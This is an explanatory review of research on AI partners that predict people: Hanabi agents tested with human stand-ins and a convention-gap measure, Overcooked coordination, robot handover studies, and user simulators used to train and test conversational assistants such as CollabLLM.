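| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *For reference: stand-ins with each other* | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |
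| *For reference: best response to a clone of all the data* | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 | 19 |

The agents above the reference rows could learn from at most the 3,079 released games, and several used no human data. Off-belief learning, which limits how much an agent reads into its partner's actions, came within two points of the stand-ins' own score without any human games. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with many different partners, did much worse. The researchers had no three-player version of off-belief learning to test.

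A low mean score can result from a few disastrous games or from poor play in most games. Losing all three lives gives a score of zero, so a few fatal misunderstandings can pull the mean far below the median. With two players, Other-Play had a respectable median of 19 but a mean below 14. Agents with a low median, such as the three-player best response to a clone, did poorly even in a typical game.

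### Does it help to explain the conventions?

We can check whether ignorance of the conventions causes the loss by comparing two versions of a test of DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 with no special training for Hanabi. The prompt described only the current state of the game in one version, and added a description of the H-group conventions in the other.

With two players, the description raised DeepSeek-R1's mean score from 5.43 to 9.91. Because the model played only 100 games in each version, chance affects its results more than the other agents'. If most scores are either zero or in the high teens, the standard error of each mean is about 0.8 points, so the 4.5-point gain is probably real. But the median stayed at zero, which means at least half of the games still ended in the loss of all lives. The remaining games must have averaged about 20 points to produce a mean of 9.91.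 When the informed model avoided losing all lives, it played nearly as well with the stand-ins as the best agents did.

With three players, the description raised the mean only from 14.38 to 14.62. Both figures were slightly above those of the other agents, but the lead is too small to mean much with 100 games. The results do not show why the model did so much better with three players, or why the conventions stopped helping. Still, a written description of a scheme was not enough for the model to follow it reliably.

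Later language models play Hanabi considerably better than chance, though most tests pair them with copies of themselves. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models from 2025 in teams of two to five. The best, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-3-mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points when the prompt listed what each player could deduce from past hints. Teams kept their points after losing their last life, so these scores are higher than they would be under the 2025 challenge's rules. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 with a copy of itself in the two-player games, but the difference from 5.43 comes from both an easier partner and more generous scoring.

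Their one test of mixed teams gave a more encouraging result. When the models had to keep track of past hints themselves, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 playing with copies of itself, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, averaged 11.3 with copies of itself. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. In teams of five, replacing one o4-mini with Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. There was no collapse like the one from 23.97 to 6.26. One plausible reason is that neither model had developed a private code by playing Hanabi with itself. But the test covered only one pair of models, with ten games for each team size and no human players, and much stronger models have since replaced both.

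### What the stand-ins leave out

The stand-ins react to what happens within a game because they take its whole history into account, but unlike people, they do not learn from one game to the next. In the 2021 study, scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second. A person can also decide the partner is hopeless, stop giving hints and refuse to play again, and scores from games with a stand-in will not reflect this.

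The stand-ins also represent a narrow group of people. The two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues used had an average score of 23.09, and none scored zero. Fukushima and Puphal report an average of 18.52 for their collection from the same website, which includes games lost on the third failed play. Agents that learn from the better games may have had no examples of how people behave when things go badly, and self-play then made the agents' play even steadier. Casual players, who have never studied the conventions, differ from the stand-ins even more. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the stand-ins must ultimately be validated in games with real people.

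### Measuring reliance on conventions

A low score with a new partner shows that something went wrong, but not which moves were to blame. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, introduced a measure that looks at each card played. Using only the hints received so far and the cards in view, a program calculates the exact probability that the play will fail. The convention gap is the average of these predictions minus the actual failure rate:

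convention gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

N is the number of plays, pᵢ is the predicted probability that play i fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would succeed. Eight unseen cards fit the hints: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of the eight are playable, so the predicted failure probability is 5/8. If players fail much less often than this when they play such cards, they are probably using more than the literal hints.

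Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. When the first two conditions hold, a lasting gap shows that the partner's choices carried extra information. But a partner who merely prefers to hint at playable cards produces a gap too, so a gap does not prove that the two players shared a convention. A gap of zero is also ambiguous, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to succeed will always have one.

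In 425 games between people on hanab.live, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. These players took risks that paid off. The cards they chose failed 5.3 percent of the time, while the card that looked safest on literal information would have failed 15.6 percent on the same turns. Pairs of hand-written programs had a gap of −0.6 points, largely because most of their plays were certain to succeed.

Fukushima and colleagues also analysed about 2,000 older games in which people played with one of three programs. People's gap was smaller in these games, at 16.4 points overall, and depended heavily on the partner. Two of the programs chose hints by reasoning about what the person would take them to mean. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without such reasoning. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards with a predicted failure rate of 38 to 41 percent. With Outer, 34.4 percent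 of their plays failed, compared with 14.4 percent with the partner that had the fewest failures. People apparently kept treating hints as suggestions to play, even when the program had not chosen them for that purpose.

Two participants accounted for more than half of the human plays in these games, so the averages are less representative than you would expect from the number of games. But the difference between Outer and the other partners also appeared when the researchers compared games played by the same person.

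### Hints about another card

In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal used the measure to compare people with five levels of off-belief learning agents. The first level takes past actions literally, and each higher level can read more into them. The gap rose from 1.57 points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5, below the 26.16 they report for people. People had a larger gap than level 5 but played worse, averaging 18.52 points per game in the same study, compared with 24.16 for level 5.

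The agents and the people shared one convention, which was to play a card when their partner had just told them its colour. Such plays made up 40.4 percent of level 5's total and 29.0 percent of the people's, and the gap was about 40 points for both. The agents lacked the indirect hint, which tells the partner to play a card other than the one it identifies, as in the finesse.

In the clearest human cases, a player received a colour hint about one card and immediately played a different card that had never been hinted. Based on literal information alone, 69.6 percent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 percent did. All plays made straight after a colour hint about a different card made up 2.64 percent of human plays, and they failed 61.3 percentage points less often than expected. For the level-5 agent, such plays made up only 0.28 percent of the total, and the difference was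 13.7 points. A team of one person and one level-5 agent could therefore agree about most hints and still misunderstand the occasional important one, though the study did not test such teams.

It did pair agents of different levels, and the results show the harm from the confident but false inferences described in the previous section. Level 1 does not use colour hints to tell its partner to play a card, but level 5 interpreted them that way. Right after a colour hint, 13.3 percent of level 5's plays failed with a level-1 partner, compared with about 1 percent when its partner was a copy of itself. The mixed team averaged 19.33 points, while two level-1 agents averaged 21.09, even though level 5 was stronger than level 1 in self-play.

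Fukushima and Puphal also tested how much two level-5 agents depend on the colour convention. When the agents could not play a card immediately after a colour hint, they lost only 2.03 points per game, because they often played it a turn later. They lost 5.77 points when they could not play any card for which they knew only the colour. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they blocked the eight situations that contributed most to the gap. The losses from blocking each situation separately added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. Established partners can find other ways to convey a meaning when one is blocked. The agents did not retrain in these tests, and the losses would probably shrink if they did.

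People can use their conventions with a new partner if both have learned the same system. On hanab.live, the gap was already 22.1 points among players who had played together only once in the collection and appeared in at most two games each. Their community had already taught them what a hint meant. The self-play agents that fell to 6.26 had no equivalent shared conventions.

The measure also shows a weakness in programs that imitate people. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the human games released for the 2025 challenge and had it play with a level-5 agent. The clone learned to play cards after colour hints, but not when to act on indirect ones. In the indirect colour-hint situation, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. It also learned to sometimes play its newest card without any hint about it, but not what made this safe, and 95.5 percent of those plays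 failed.

Part of the trouble is that the clone saw few examples of these rare plays. A clone of the level-5 agent became more faithful as its training games increased from 1,858 to 20,000. The stand-ins in the challenge learned from far more games than the human clone did and then improved through self-play, so they may have kept the indirect hints. Fukushima and Puphal did not test the stand-ins. Until someone does, a good score with them is weaker evidence about the rare conventions than about the common ones.

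### Overcooked and the planner that expects too much

In Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen, both players can see everything, so the main difficulty is predicting what the partner will do next. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version in which two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it for 20 points. On each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The team tries to deliver as many soups as possible in 400 steps.

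The five kitchens pose different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks easily block each other, and another is a ring where they collide unless they go around in the same direction. In a third, neither cook can make a soup alone.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a planner in one of these kitchens. One soup is ready, and another pot still needs an onion. The human is near both the finished soup and the dishes, but because of the layout the team would do best if the human fetched an onion and the assistant served the soup. The planner assumes the human will see this and turn around, so it heads for the dishes. But the human sees the finished soup nearby and also goes for a dish. As a result, both try to serve the same soup and neither fills the other pot.

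The planner that the researchers tested calculates the best plan for both cooks, takes the first step of its own part, observes what the human does, and then calculates a new plan. Each new plan still assumes that the human will behave optimally from then on, even if the human has been moving slowly or has chosen the wrong task.

Assuming that the human will play perfectly would do less harm in a competitive game than in a cooperative one. Carroll and colleagues give a small example in which an AI system chooses a branch that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent and gives it 7 if the opponent blunders. In a cooperative version, the system chooses the branch that would give the team 8 points if the human played perfectly, but the human makes a mistake and the team gets 1.

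### Tests with a model of the human and with people

To test whether a more realistic partner model helps, Carroll and colleagues made about 16 recordings of pairs of people playing in each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a behavioural clone on each half. The assistants trained with one clone as their partner model and were tested with the other, which stood in for the human.

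Agents trained only with other agents did very well with partners trained the same way and much worse with the simulated human. They often did no better with the simulated human than a plain clone did. Both results held for ordinary self-play and for population-based training, in which several agents learn by playing with one another. An agent trained to respond best to the first clone did considerably better when tested with the second.

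The planner also lost much of its score with the simulated human, mainly because its plans assumed people move faster than they do. It improved when the researchers gave it the exact model of the simulated human it was playing with. But when it planned with the first clone and played with the second, it got stuck in loops and could do worse than with no human data. A partner model based on real people helped the learning agent even when somewhat inaccurate, but the planner needed an accurate one. The researchers tested planning in only two kitchens because the calculations were too slow in the others.

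Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played in all five kitchens with one of the three learning agents. The agent trained with the human clone scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, people scored more with it than pairs of people had scored together. It did less well where the clone was a poor model of human play.

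In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom one, the agent waited for soup from the top. In the ring, the self-play agents usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with a person going the other way until the person gave in. The agent trained with the clone used both pots and often adapted to the person's route.

The advantage was smaller with people than in the simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around the agents. In the cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always carried soup to the counter by the same path, even if someone was standing there, and people learned to stay out of the way. The score then improves, but only because the human does the coordinating.

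### Are the humans simply playing badly?

A sceptic might reply that teams score less with people because people play more slowly and less accurately than a self-play agent's copy of itself. On this view, the drop is not evidence about the agent's partner model.

Carroll and colleagues answer this with what they call a gold standard, an agent trained directly with the simulated human that appears in the test. Let s be the self-play agent, h the simulated human and g the gold-standard agent. With J again standing for the average total reward, the drop splits into two parts:

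J(s, s) − J(s, h) = [J(s, s) − J(g, h)] + [J(g, h) − J(s, h)]

The first bracket is the team's loss even when the assistant has trained for this particular human, so it includes the loss from the human's weaker play. The second bracket compares two assistants with the same human. The human is equally slow and clumsy in both cases, so the difference must come from the assistants. In Overcooked, the gold-standard agent scored less with the simulated human than self-play agents scored with themselves, so the first bracket was above zero. But the second bracket was also large. Training does not always find the best policy, so an even better assistant may exist, in which case the second bracket understates the avoidable loss.

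Scores from the 2025 Hanabi challenge allow a rough version of the same calculation. In two-player games, the ordinary self-play agent averaged 10.16 with the human stand-ins, while the stand-ins averaged 22.76 with each other. A better-suited partner could therefore have scored at least 12.6 points more with the same stand-ins. Even if the self-play agent scored a perfect 25 with itself, those 12.6 points would be 85 percent of its drop in score when paired with the stand-ins. In three-player games, the figures are 14.5 points and 78 percent.

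Neither calculation uses real people, since nobody can train an agent with the same person for millions of steps. In the test with 60 people, participants of presumably similar ability scored more when their assistant had trained with a human model, which supports the same conclusion less directly.

The clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it encounters a wider range of situations. That result may be due to this variety rather than to the clone's resemblance to people. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely. Population-based training should also have made agents more robust, but those agents failed in similar ways, and the planner could handle any situation in the kitchen yet still lost points by planning for a more capable partner than it had. They accept, however, that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of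 the loss, and they did not run an experiment that could settle the question.

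## What happens when a robot times a handover to a predicted person?

An Overcooked agent that mispredicts its partner loses time and points. A robot that mispredicts the person it is handing an object to can also interrupt their work, knock something over or drop the object. Handovers last only a few seconds and both partners usually want the same outcome, but they have to agree on several things people rarely say aloud.

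*Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) divides a handover into two phases. In the pre-handover phase, the partners signal that an object should change hands, the giver picks it up, and both prepare for the exchange. The physical phase starts when the receiver touches the object and ends when the giver has let go completely. People coordinate with speech, gaze, posture and the way they hold the object, and each predicts what the other will do. A robot giver has to predict whether the person wants the object, when they will be ready for it, where their hand will be, and when it is safe to let go. A robot receiver has to make the corresponding predictions about a human giver.

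### What a wrong prediction costs

If a robot misjudges whether someone wants an object, it either reaches into their workspace unnecessarily or leaves a request unanswered. If it misjudges when they will be ready, it may hold out the object while their hands are full, or keep them waiting with nothing to do. If it misjudges the meeting point, the person has to stretch, or the arm hits whatever is standing there. If it misjudges when to let go, it either drops the object or makes the person pull against its grip.

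Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, studied the moment of release with 68 people who had never physically interacted with the robot. The robot held out an object, asked the person to take it back, and opened its gripper when it measured a pull of at least 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object. This popular rule relies on people pulling on an object they want. Some did and got the object within three seconds of touching it. Others pulled too gently at first, and some just held the object or told the robot to let go. The robot did not act on spoken commands, so these people had to wait for a timer that opened the gripper ten seconds after the request.

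Over repeated handovers, 48 of the 68 participants changed how they took the object, so the robot could not have solved this by classifying each person once. Twenty-seven of them switched between pulling enough to trigger the release and not pulling enough.

### Planning both halves of the movement

A robot can also plan the person's movement along with its own. Fishman, Paxton and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Interaction Models for Optimized Human-Robot Teamwork*, did this for a robot arm that takes an object from a person's hand. They used model-predictive control, a method that plans a short way ahead, carries out only the beginning of the plan, and then plans again from the latest observation. Each time, the planner looks for the pair of movements, one for the robot and one for the person, that minimises

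λ_R × (cost of the robot's movement) + λ_A × (cost of the person's movement) + λ_I × (final distance between gripper and hand)²

The weights λ set how much each part matters. The planner penalizes the robot for moving fast, accelerating sharply, getting too close to an obstacle, nearing a joint limit or pointing its gripper the wrong way. It models the person's hand as a floating ball with similar penalties for speed, acceleration and obstacles. To tune this hand model, the researchers recorded 29 reaches around an obstacle and tried 6,561 parameter settings on 26 of them. On the other three, the predicted hand position was off by an average of 9.6 cm. The robot replans seven or eight times a second and tries to grasp the object when it comes within 10 cm.

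In effect, the planner treats the person's arm as a second arm of its own. It assumes that the person wants the handover to happen, weighs effort and smoothness as the formula does, and will respond optimally to the robot's plan, as if they could read it. Fishman and colleagues accept that people generally cannot know the robot's intention. They argue that this doesn't matter at the joint optimum, where each partner's movement is already the best response to the other's. But this requires a single best joint plan, which both partners must know in advance or communicate unambiguously as they go. If two routes around an obstacle are equally good, the partners face one of Lewis's coordination problems, and this planner cannot represent uncertainty about which route the person has in mind.

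When the person does something the planner didn't predict, it treats the difference as a disturbance and replans. Fishman and colleagues state that the robot and person will stay close to the joint optimum if the model predicts the person well enough for replanning to compensate for the errors. This is nearly true by definition, since they do not say how accurate the predictions must be.

Replanning also helps little if every new plan repeats the same mistake. In a simplified case, the gripper and the hand are 60 cm apart, moving takes equal effort for both partners, and the planner always plans for them to meet three seconds later. It plans for each partner to cover 30 cm, so the robot sets off at about 10 cm per second. But the person has stopped to let the robot come to them. When the gap has shrunk to 30 cm, the latest plan has each partner covering 15 cm in the next three seconds, and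 the robot slows to 5 cm per second. The robot keeps slowing as it gets closer because each plan leaves half of the remaining distance to a person who is standing still.

Fishman and colleagues describe this problem and note that a person may well stop for safety. Ideally, they write, the robot would detect that the person had stopped and head for their current position. As an approximation, their planner rewards both partners for getting close to where the other was when the latest plan began. It applies this reward at every step so the robot does not keep postponing the meeting to the end of its three-second plan.

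In simulation, predicting the person did not raise the success rate. Fishman and colleagues ran 300 trials in which the robot had to reach a moving hand within twice the time the hand took to complete its movement. The joint planner succeeded in 57 percent of them, while a planner that headed for the hand's current position succeeded in 62 percent. A third method, which drew the two straight towards each other with hardly any planning ahead, succeeded in 43 percent.

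The simulated hand followed a fixed path and never reacted to the robot, and some of its random paths went through obstacles. Fishman and colleagues expect their joint planner to do better with a cooperative partner, but they did not measure its success rate with one. In the trials where all three methods succeeded, the joint planner's time differed from the hand's by an average of 27 percent, compared with 35 and 37 percent for the other two. The prediction therefore seems to have improved timing when the hand moved roughly as expected, but not to have reduced failures when it did not.

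The robot also needs to know where the hand is now. In a separate simulation with 50 trials, the joint planner always succeeded when the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 5 cm. Its success rate fell to 86 percent at 10 cm and 66 percent at 15 cm.

### A robot that mistook painting for a request

In Fishman and colleagues' tests, the person only had to hand over the object. When a person is working at a bench, a robot first has to decide whether their movement involves the robot at all. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, tested a mobile robot that carried materials in a basket between a storage desk and a person building and painting a wooden birdhouse.

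The robot learned from 20 earlier sessions, in which a hidden human operator had controlled it through 565 handovers. Neural networks learned to use the positions of 25 points on the person's upper body to predict when the operator would send the robot over, extend its arm and end the transfer, and which of three positions the operator would choose for the basket.

On recordings held back from training, the three timing predictions were right 98 to 99 percent of the time. But the researchers had balanced the data by discarding most of the moments when the operator was not about to act, and such moments make up most of the time spent crafting. With an error rate of 1.8 percent, a network that made a prediction every tenth of a second, the interval used in the recordings, would be wrong about 650 times an hour. Many of these errors would come in clusters, but a single false alarm can be enough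 to set the robot moving.

Twenty new participants then worked with the autonomous robot for about an hour each, while an observer rated every handover. The researchers had complete records for 16 participants, covering 574 handovers. On average, the observer rated 46 percent of a participant's handovers as good, 37 percent as bad and 16 percent as neutral. The observer had rated far fewer as bad when the human operator controlled the robot.

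Bad timing was the most common problem during assembly and painting. The robot mistook people's gestures for the start of a handover and interrupted them by driving over or stretching out its arm. The observer noted timing errors with 12 of the 20 participants during assembly and 15 during painting. The networks had learned what people's bodies looked like just before the operator acted, and they responded the same way to similar movements by people who were only using a brush or fitting two pieces together.

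During the preparation stage, when participants received items such as gloves, the most common error had a different cause. Once the robot predicted that a transfer was complete, it began retracting its arm and stopped monitoring the person. If the person then signalled that they had something to give back, the robot could not wait or respond. The observer saw this error with 11 of the 20 participants, mainly when they tried to take one object and return another in the same visit. Participants had fewer of these two-way exchanges than in the operator's sessions, and more one-way deliveries and collections.

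The designers had some reason to think the robot could safely stop watching at this point, because the operator had paused the arm while pulling it in during only 2.3 percent of the recorded handovers. But the operator seldom needed to pause because they could usually tell whether the person had finished. A network that was worse at judging this would need to pause more often, and it had no way to do so.

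The robot also made mistakes about where to hold the basket. It tracked people's bodies but not the objects on the desk, so it could reach into the middle and hit the birdhouse. In the 574 handovers, it never used the position on the participant's left. The operator had rarely used that position either, and 19 of the 20 people in the training sessions were right-handed. The only left-handed participant in the new study was one of three who complained about the robot's choice of location.

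### Should the robot wait for a busy person?

A robot that can tell when someone is busy must still decide how to respond. Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu (2015), in *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers*, first watched eight pairs of people unload a dish rack. When the receiver also had to match patterns on the dishes to places on a shelf, the giver slowed down or waited. The researchers counted 79 such waits over 96 handovers.

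They then programmed a robot arm to hand over dishes in three ways. The proactive robot fetched and held out the next dish as soon as it could, whether or not the person was ready. The reactive robot did not fetch the next dish until the person had finished with the last one. The adaptive robot imitated the human givers. It estimated what the person was doing by comparing their hand and arm movements with the 35 most similar moments in the recordings. If the person had spent more than 1.36 seconds putting a dish away (the average time without a second task), the robot slowed down and then waited before offering the next one.

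Each of 24 participants tried all three methods, with and without an extra task. When they only had to put dishes on a shelf, the methods made no measurable difference, because people worked faster than the robot could fetch the dishes. In the extra task, each dish carried an arithmetic problem such as 7 × 2 − 2 + 6 ÷ 3 − 9 + 2 × 8 ÷ 4, and the answer showed where on the shelf the dish belonged. With this task added, the proactive robot was the fastest, followed by the adaptive robot and then the reactive one.

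People nevertheless rated the proactive robot as less fluent, intelligent, aware and patient than the reactive and adaptive robots. One participant described holding a plate while still working out the problem and "feeling like I have to pick up the next plate". Another found the reactive robot "almost too slow". The adaptive robot got similar ratings to the reactive one and finished sooner.

The proactive robot also did best on the standard objective measures of fluent teamwork, such as how much of the time both partners are active. A planner that maximised those measures would choose proactive behaviour, even though the robot's human partners found it less fluent. Better predictions would not fix this, because the planner would still be wrong about what people want from the handover.

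### Following the hand instead of predicting it

Faris, Tadeja and Forni (2025), in *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers*, tested a robot receiver that does not predict the path of the person's hand at all. The controller behaves as if springs connected the gripper to the object, so if the person moves the object, the gripper follows. Each spring pulls with a force of

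F_max × tanh(k × distance / F_max)

At short distances this force is close to k × distance, as with an ordinary spring, and at long distances it levels off at F_max, so the robot never pulls too hard. A soft spring with a high maximum force brings the gripper in from far away, and a stiff one with a low maximum holds it in place near the object. Another virtual force pushes the gripper away from the space in front of the hand. The gripper starts to close only when the hand has almost stopped, and it opens again if the hand moves away.

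In 20 trials, the researchers moved a box after the robot began its final approach, and the robot still grasped it every time. They excluded trials in which communication or hand tracking failed. They then asked 16 people to move the box once while the robot was approaching. With the same settings and a headset that showed the intended grasp, the robot succeeded in 98 percent of handovers and took 4.9 seconds on average.

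This shows that a robot can cope with a movement it did not predict. It is weaker evidence about uncooperative people, because the participants moved the box when the researchers told them to and then held still. Nobody in the user study was supposed to refuse the handover or take the box back. The robot also did not have to infer that the person meant to give it the box, whereas the crafting assistant often got the person's intention wrong.

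Faris and colleagues also tried a slower version that required people to bring the box closer themselves. Four of the 16 participants preferred it and said they liked being involved and compensating for the robot's inaccuracies. Several people were unsure when to hand over the box.

### When people make up for the robot's mistakes

People often help a struggling robot unprompted, so a high success rate can hide wrong predictions. *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (Calvert, Tran and colleagues, 2022) compared four paths for a robot arm offering an object. The 32 participants completed 385 handovers, and the researchers counted only one failure, when someone took the object with the left hand instead of the right. They found no significant differences between the paths in timing or people's ratings.

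The timings suggest why. The arm took four seconds to get to the handover point, and people started to reach for the object 4.15 to 4.28 seconds after the arm set off, depending on the path. On average, they waited until the arm had stopped. Someone who waits can take the object after almost any approach, so the success rate is weak evidence of whether the robot's movement helped people coordinate.

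A more recent system shows how many errors a success rate can leave out. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) reports 7 failures in 85 handovers, a success rate of about 92 percent. The researchers also recorded 4 wrong estimates of the person's hand position, 6 motion-planning problems and 8 misalignments that led to adjustments after the handover instead of failure. They take this as a sign that the system is robust, but if the person made the adjustments, some of that robustness came from the person.

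Compensation can also affect what people report. Only 10 of the 20 participants in the crafting study mentioned timing errors when interviewed, although the observer had noted such errors with 15 of them during painting alone. Tian and colleagues suggest that participants paid more attention to the crafting as a whole than to individual handovers. In a small study in *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (Christen, 2025), people could not distinguish robots trained on synthetic human movements from robots trained on recorded ones. The synthetic movements may be a good substitute, or people may have adapted to both robots and so not noticed a difference.

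Help can make things worse if the robot does not expect it. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes 39 encounters between members of the public and a coffee-making robot, 25 of which included at least one error. Some people tried to help but did the wrong thing, which caused further errors. The robot could not recognise that they were helping, and they blamed the robot for the result.

Researchers could directly measure how much people help a robot by counting how often they wait, re-grip an object or move it to suit the robot. If two robots have the same success rate but people adjust to one of them twice as often, that robot is probably predicting people less well.

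### Planning for whatever the person decides

A robot can prepare for several courses of human action instead of predicting one. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) criticises an established framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for assuming that the human will follow the policy the planner computed for them. Such a policy may be too complex to explain or learn. But dropping this assumption makes planning circular, because the person's actions depend on the robot's behaviour, which the planner has not yet chosen.

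In *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023) treat the human as uncontrollable. Their planner gives the robot a response to every choice the human can make in its model of the task. In their example, a person and a robot cook pasta together. The person may salt the water first or leave the kitchen to fetch the pasta, and the robot has a plan for each case.

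The planner also tracks what the person believes. If the robot salts the water while the person is away, they cannot see this when they return and may add salt again. To prevent this, the robot can either tell them or wait until they are back before adding the salt. It does not mention that it has cleaned the counter, because that does not affect what the person will do next.

This planner found a valid plan for all 1,536 computer-generated problems, while an earlier version that did not track beliefs in this way solved about 19 percent. The robot told the person something in about 73 percent of the new plans, or 68 percent when it could also delay an action until the person was there to see it. The plans were valid under the model, but no people took part, so the tests did not check whether the model described people correctly.

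This approach doesn't rely on a single prediction, but it has limits. Someone has to write down which actions the person might take and what the person knows about the task, and the robot has no plan for anything left out. The planner builds the whole tree of possibilities before it searches for a plan, and the tree grows quickly. Three options at each of ten human decisions give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of human choices alone. The planner also assumes that only one partner acts at a time, but in a handover both move at once. Even if a cook has only a few possible next steps, their hand can take any number of paths through the air, so the robot still has to predict the hand's movement or follow it.

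Later work relaxes some of these limits. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) extends the planner to people who leave for a while and return with their own idea of what the robot has probably done. *A Model of Concurrent and Compliant Human-Robot Joint Action* (2024) lets both partners act at the same time and has the robot fit in with whatever the person decides, including a decision to do nothing. In a user study with a simulated robot, participants liked this robot significantly more than one that always imposed its decisions, and it satisfied their preferences better. The study did not compare it with a robot that tries to predict what the person wants and adjusts when it is wrong, which would have been a harder test.

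## What happens when a conversational assistant is built around simulated users?

A conversational assistant has to predict what someone will type next, which could be almost anything, while a robot that takes a cup from someone only has to predict where one hand will go. Developers of assistants therefore rely on user simulators, programs that play the human in a conversation. Most are now language models prompted with a description of a person and a goal. A user simulator is another kind of partner model because it makes some user messages likely and others unlikely, given the conversation so far.

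Developers can train an assistant by having it talk with a user simulator and rewarding good conversations, which pushes it towards a best response to the simulated user. They can also test a finished assistant with the simulator and report how many tasks it completes. Or the assistant can simulate the user's next few messages before replying, much as SPARTA plays out a Hanabi game before choosing a move. The simulator's influence is hardest to trace when it is used for training, because the finished assistant contains no simulator to inspect or replace.

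Learned dialogue systems have used simulated users since about 2000, at first hand-written rules and statistical models. In 2005, Schatzmann and colleagues reported that a system trained with a crude simulated user could do well with that simulator and fail with a more sophisticated one.

### How CollabLLM judges a reply by what follows

Developers usually train language models by rewarding each reply on its own merits. A complete-looking answer to a vague request then tends to beat a question, even if the user later has to correct it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply according to how the rest of the conversation goes. For each candidate reply, the method works as follows:

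1. The program adds the reply to the conversation.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user and continues the conversation with the assistant for up to two more turns. Its prompt contains the user's goal, such as the finished article the user has in mind. The assistant cannot see this goal.
3. The program scores the whole conversation.
4. It repeats the simulation to get three possible futures and averages their scores.
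5. Training makes replies with high averages more likely.

The score of one simulated future is

task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating.

The task score compares the final product with a reference, for example by running tests on the code. Tokens are the word pieces that the user reads and writes. For coding, the penalty per token, λ, is 0.0005, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens loses 0.5 points, and the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. The last term is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the assistant was.

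These rollouts happen only during training, so the simulated user's habits affect the finished model's replies to real people only through what the model has learned.

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model guessed at the details and wrote code that converted everything to lower case and removed punctuation and common words, none of which the user had requested. The user objected, but the final code was still wrong. The trained model first asked which method to use and how to handle errors, and its code passed every test. A judge that rated only the immediate replies had scored the original model's guess above the trained model's questions.

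The simulator is prompted to be vague at first, to make occasional mistakes, and to provide the necessary information when the assistant asks for it. The last instruction may make asking questions look more useful than it is. Suppose a guess succeeds 60 percent of the time, and a question leads to success whenever the user answers it. With a simulated user who always answers, asking succeeds every time. If half of real users leave instead of answering, asking succeeds only 50 percent of the time, and guessing would have been better. Planning for a user who always answers is the same mistake as planning for a human who always follows advice.

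On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on about 53 percent of the ambiguous ones and 28 percent of the clear ones, compared with 15 percent and 4 percent for GPT-4o.

In simulated tests, the trained model's task scores averaged 18.5 percent higher, in relative terms, than those of the same base model prompted to ask questions. The share of coding tasks solved rose from 11 to 13 percent, and the share of maths problems solved rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent.

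Wu and colleagues then had 201 online workers write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants. They report 17.6 percent higher satisfaction with the trained model, and people spent 10.4 percent less time with it than with the original model. Training on simulated users can therefore produce an assistant that real people prefer. But some of the improvement may have come from copying a stronger model rather than from simulating future turns. The trained model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and the much stronger GPT-4o played the assistant in its first training conversations. In simulated document editing, rewarding future turns worked better than rewarding only the immediate reply, but the study with people did not include that comparison.

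### Users who withhold or misstate what they want

People often leave out part of a request, get a detail wrong or change their mind. An assistant built for complete requests will then act on a guess, as the original model did with the text file. Tests with simulated users can miss this weakness if the simulators provide too much information too early.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how simulated users differ from human ones in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, which tests how an AI agent serves airline and retail customers by talking with them and changing records in a database. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

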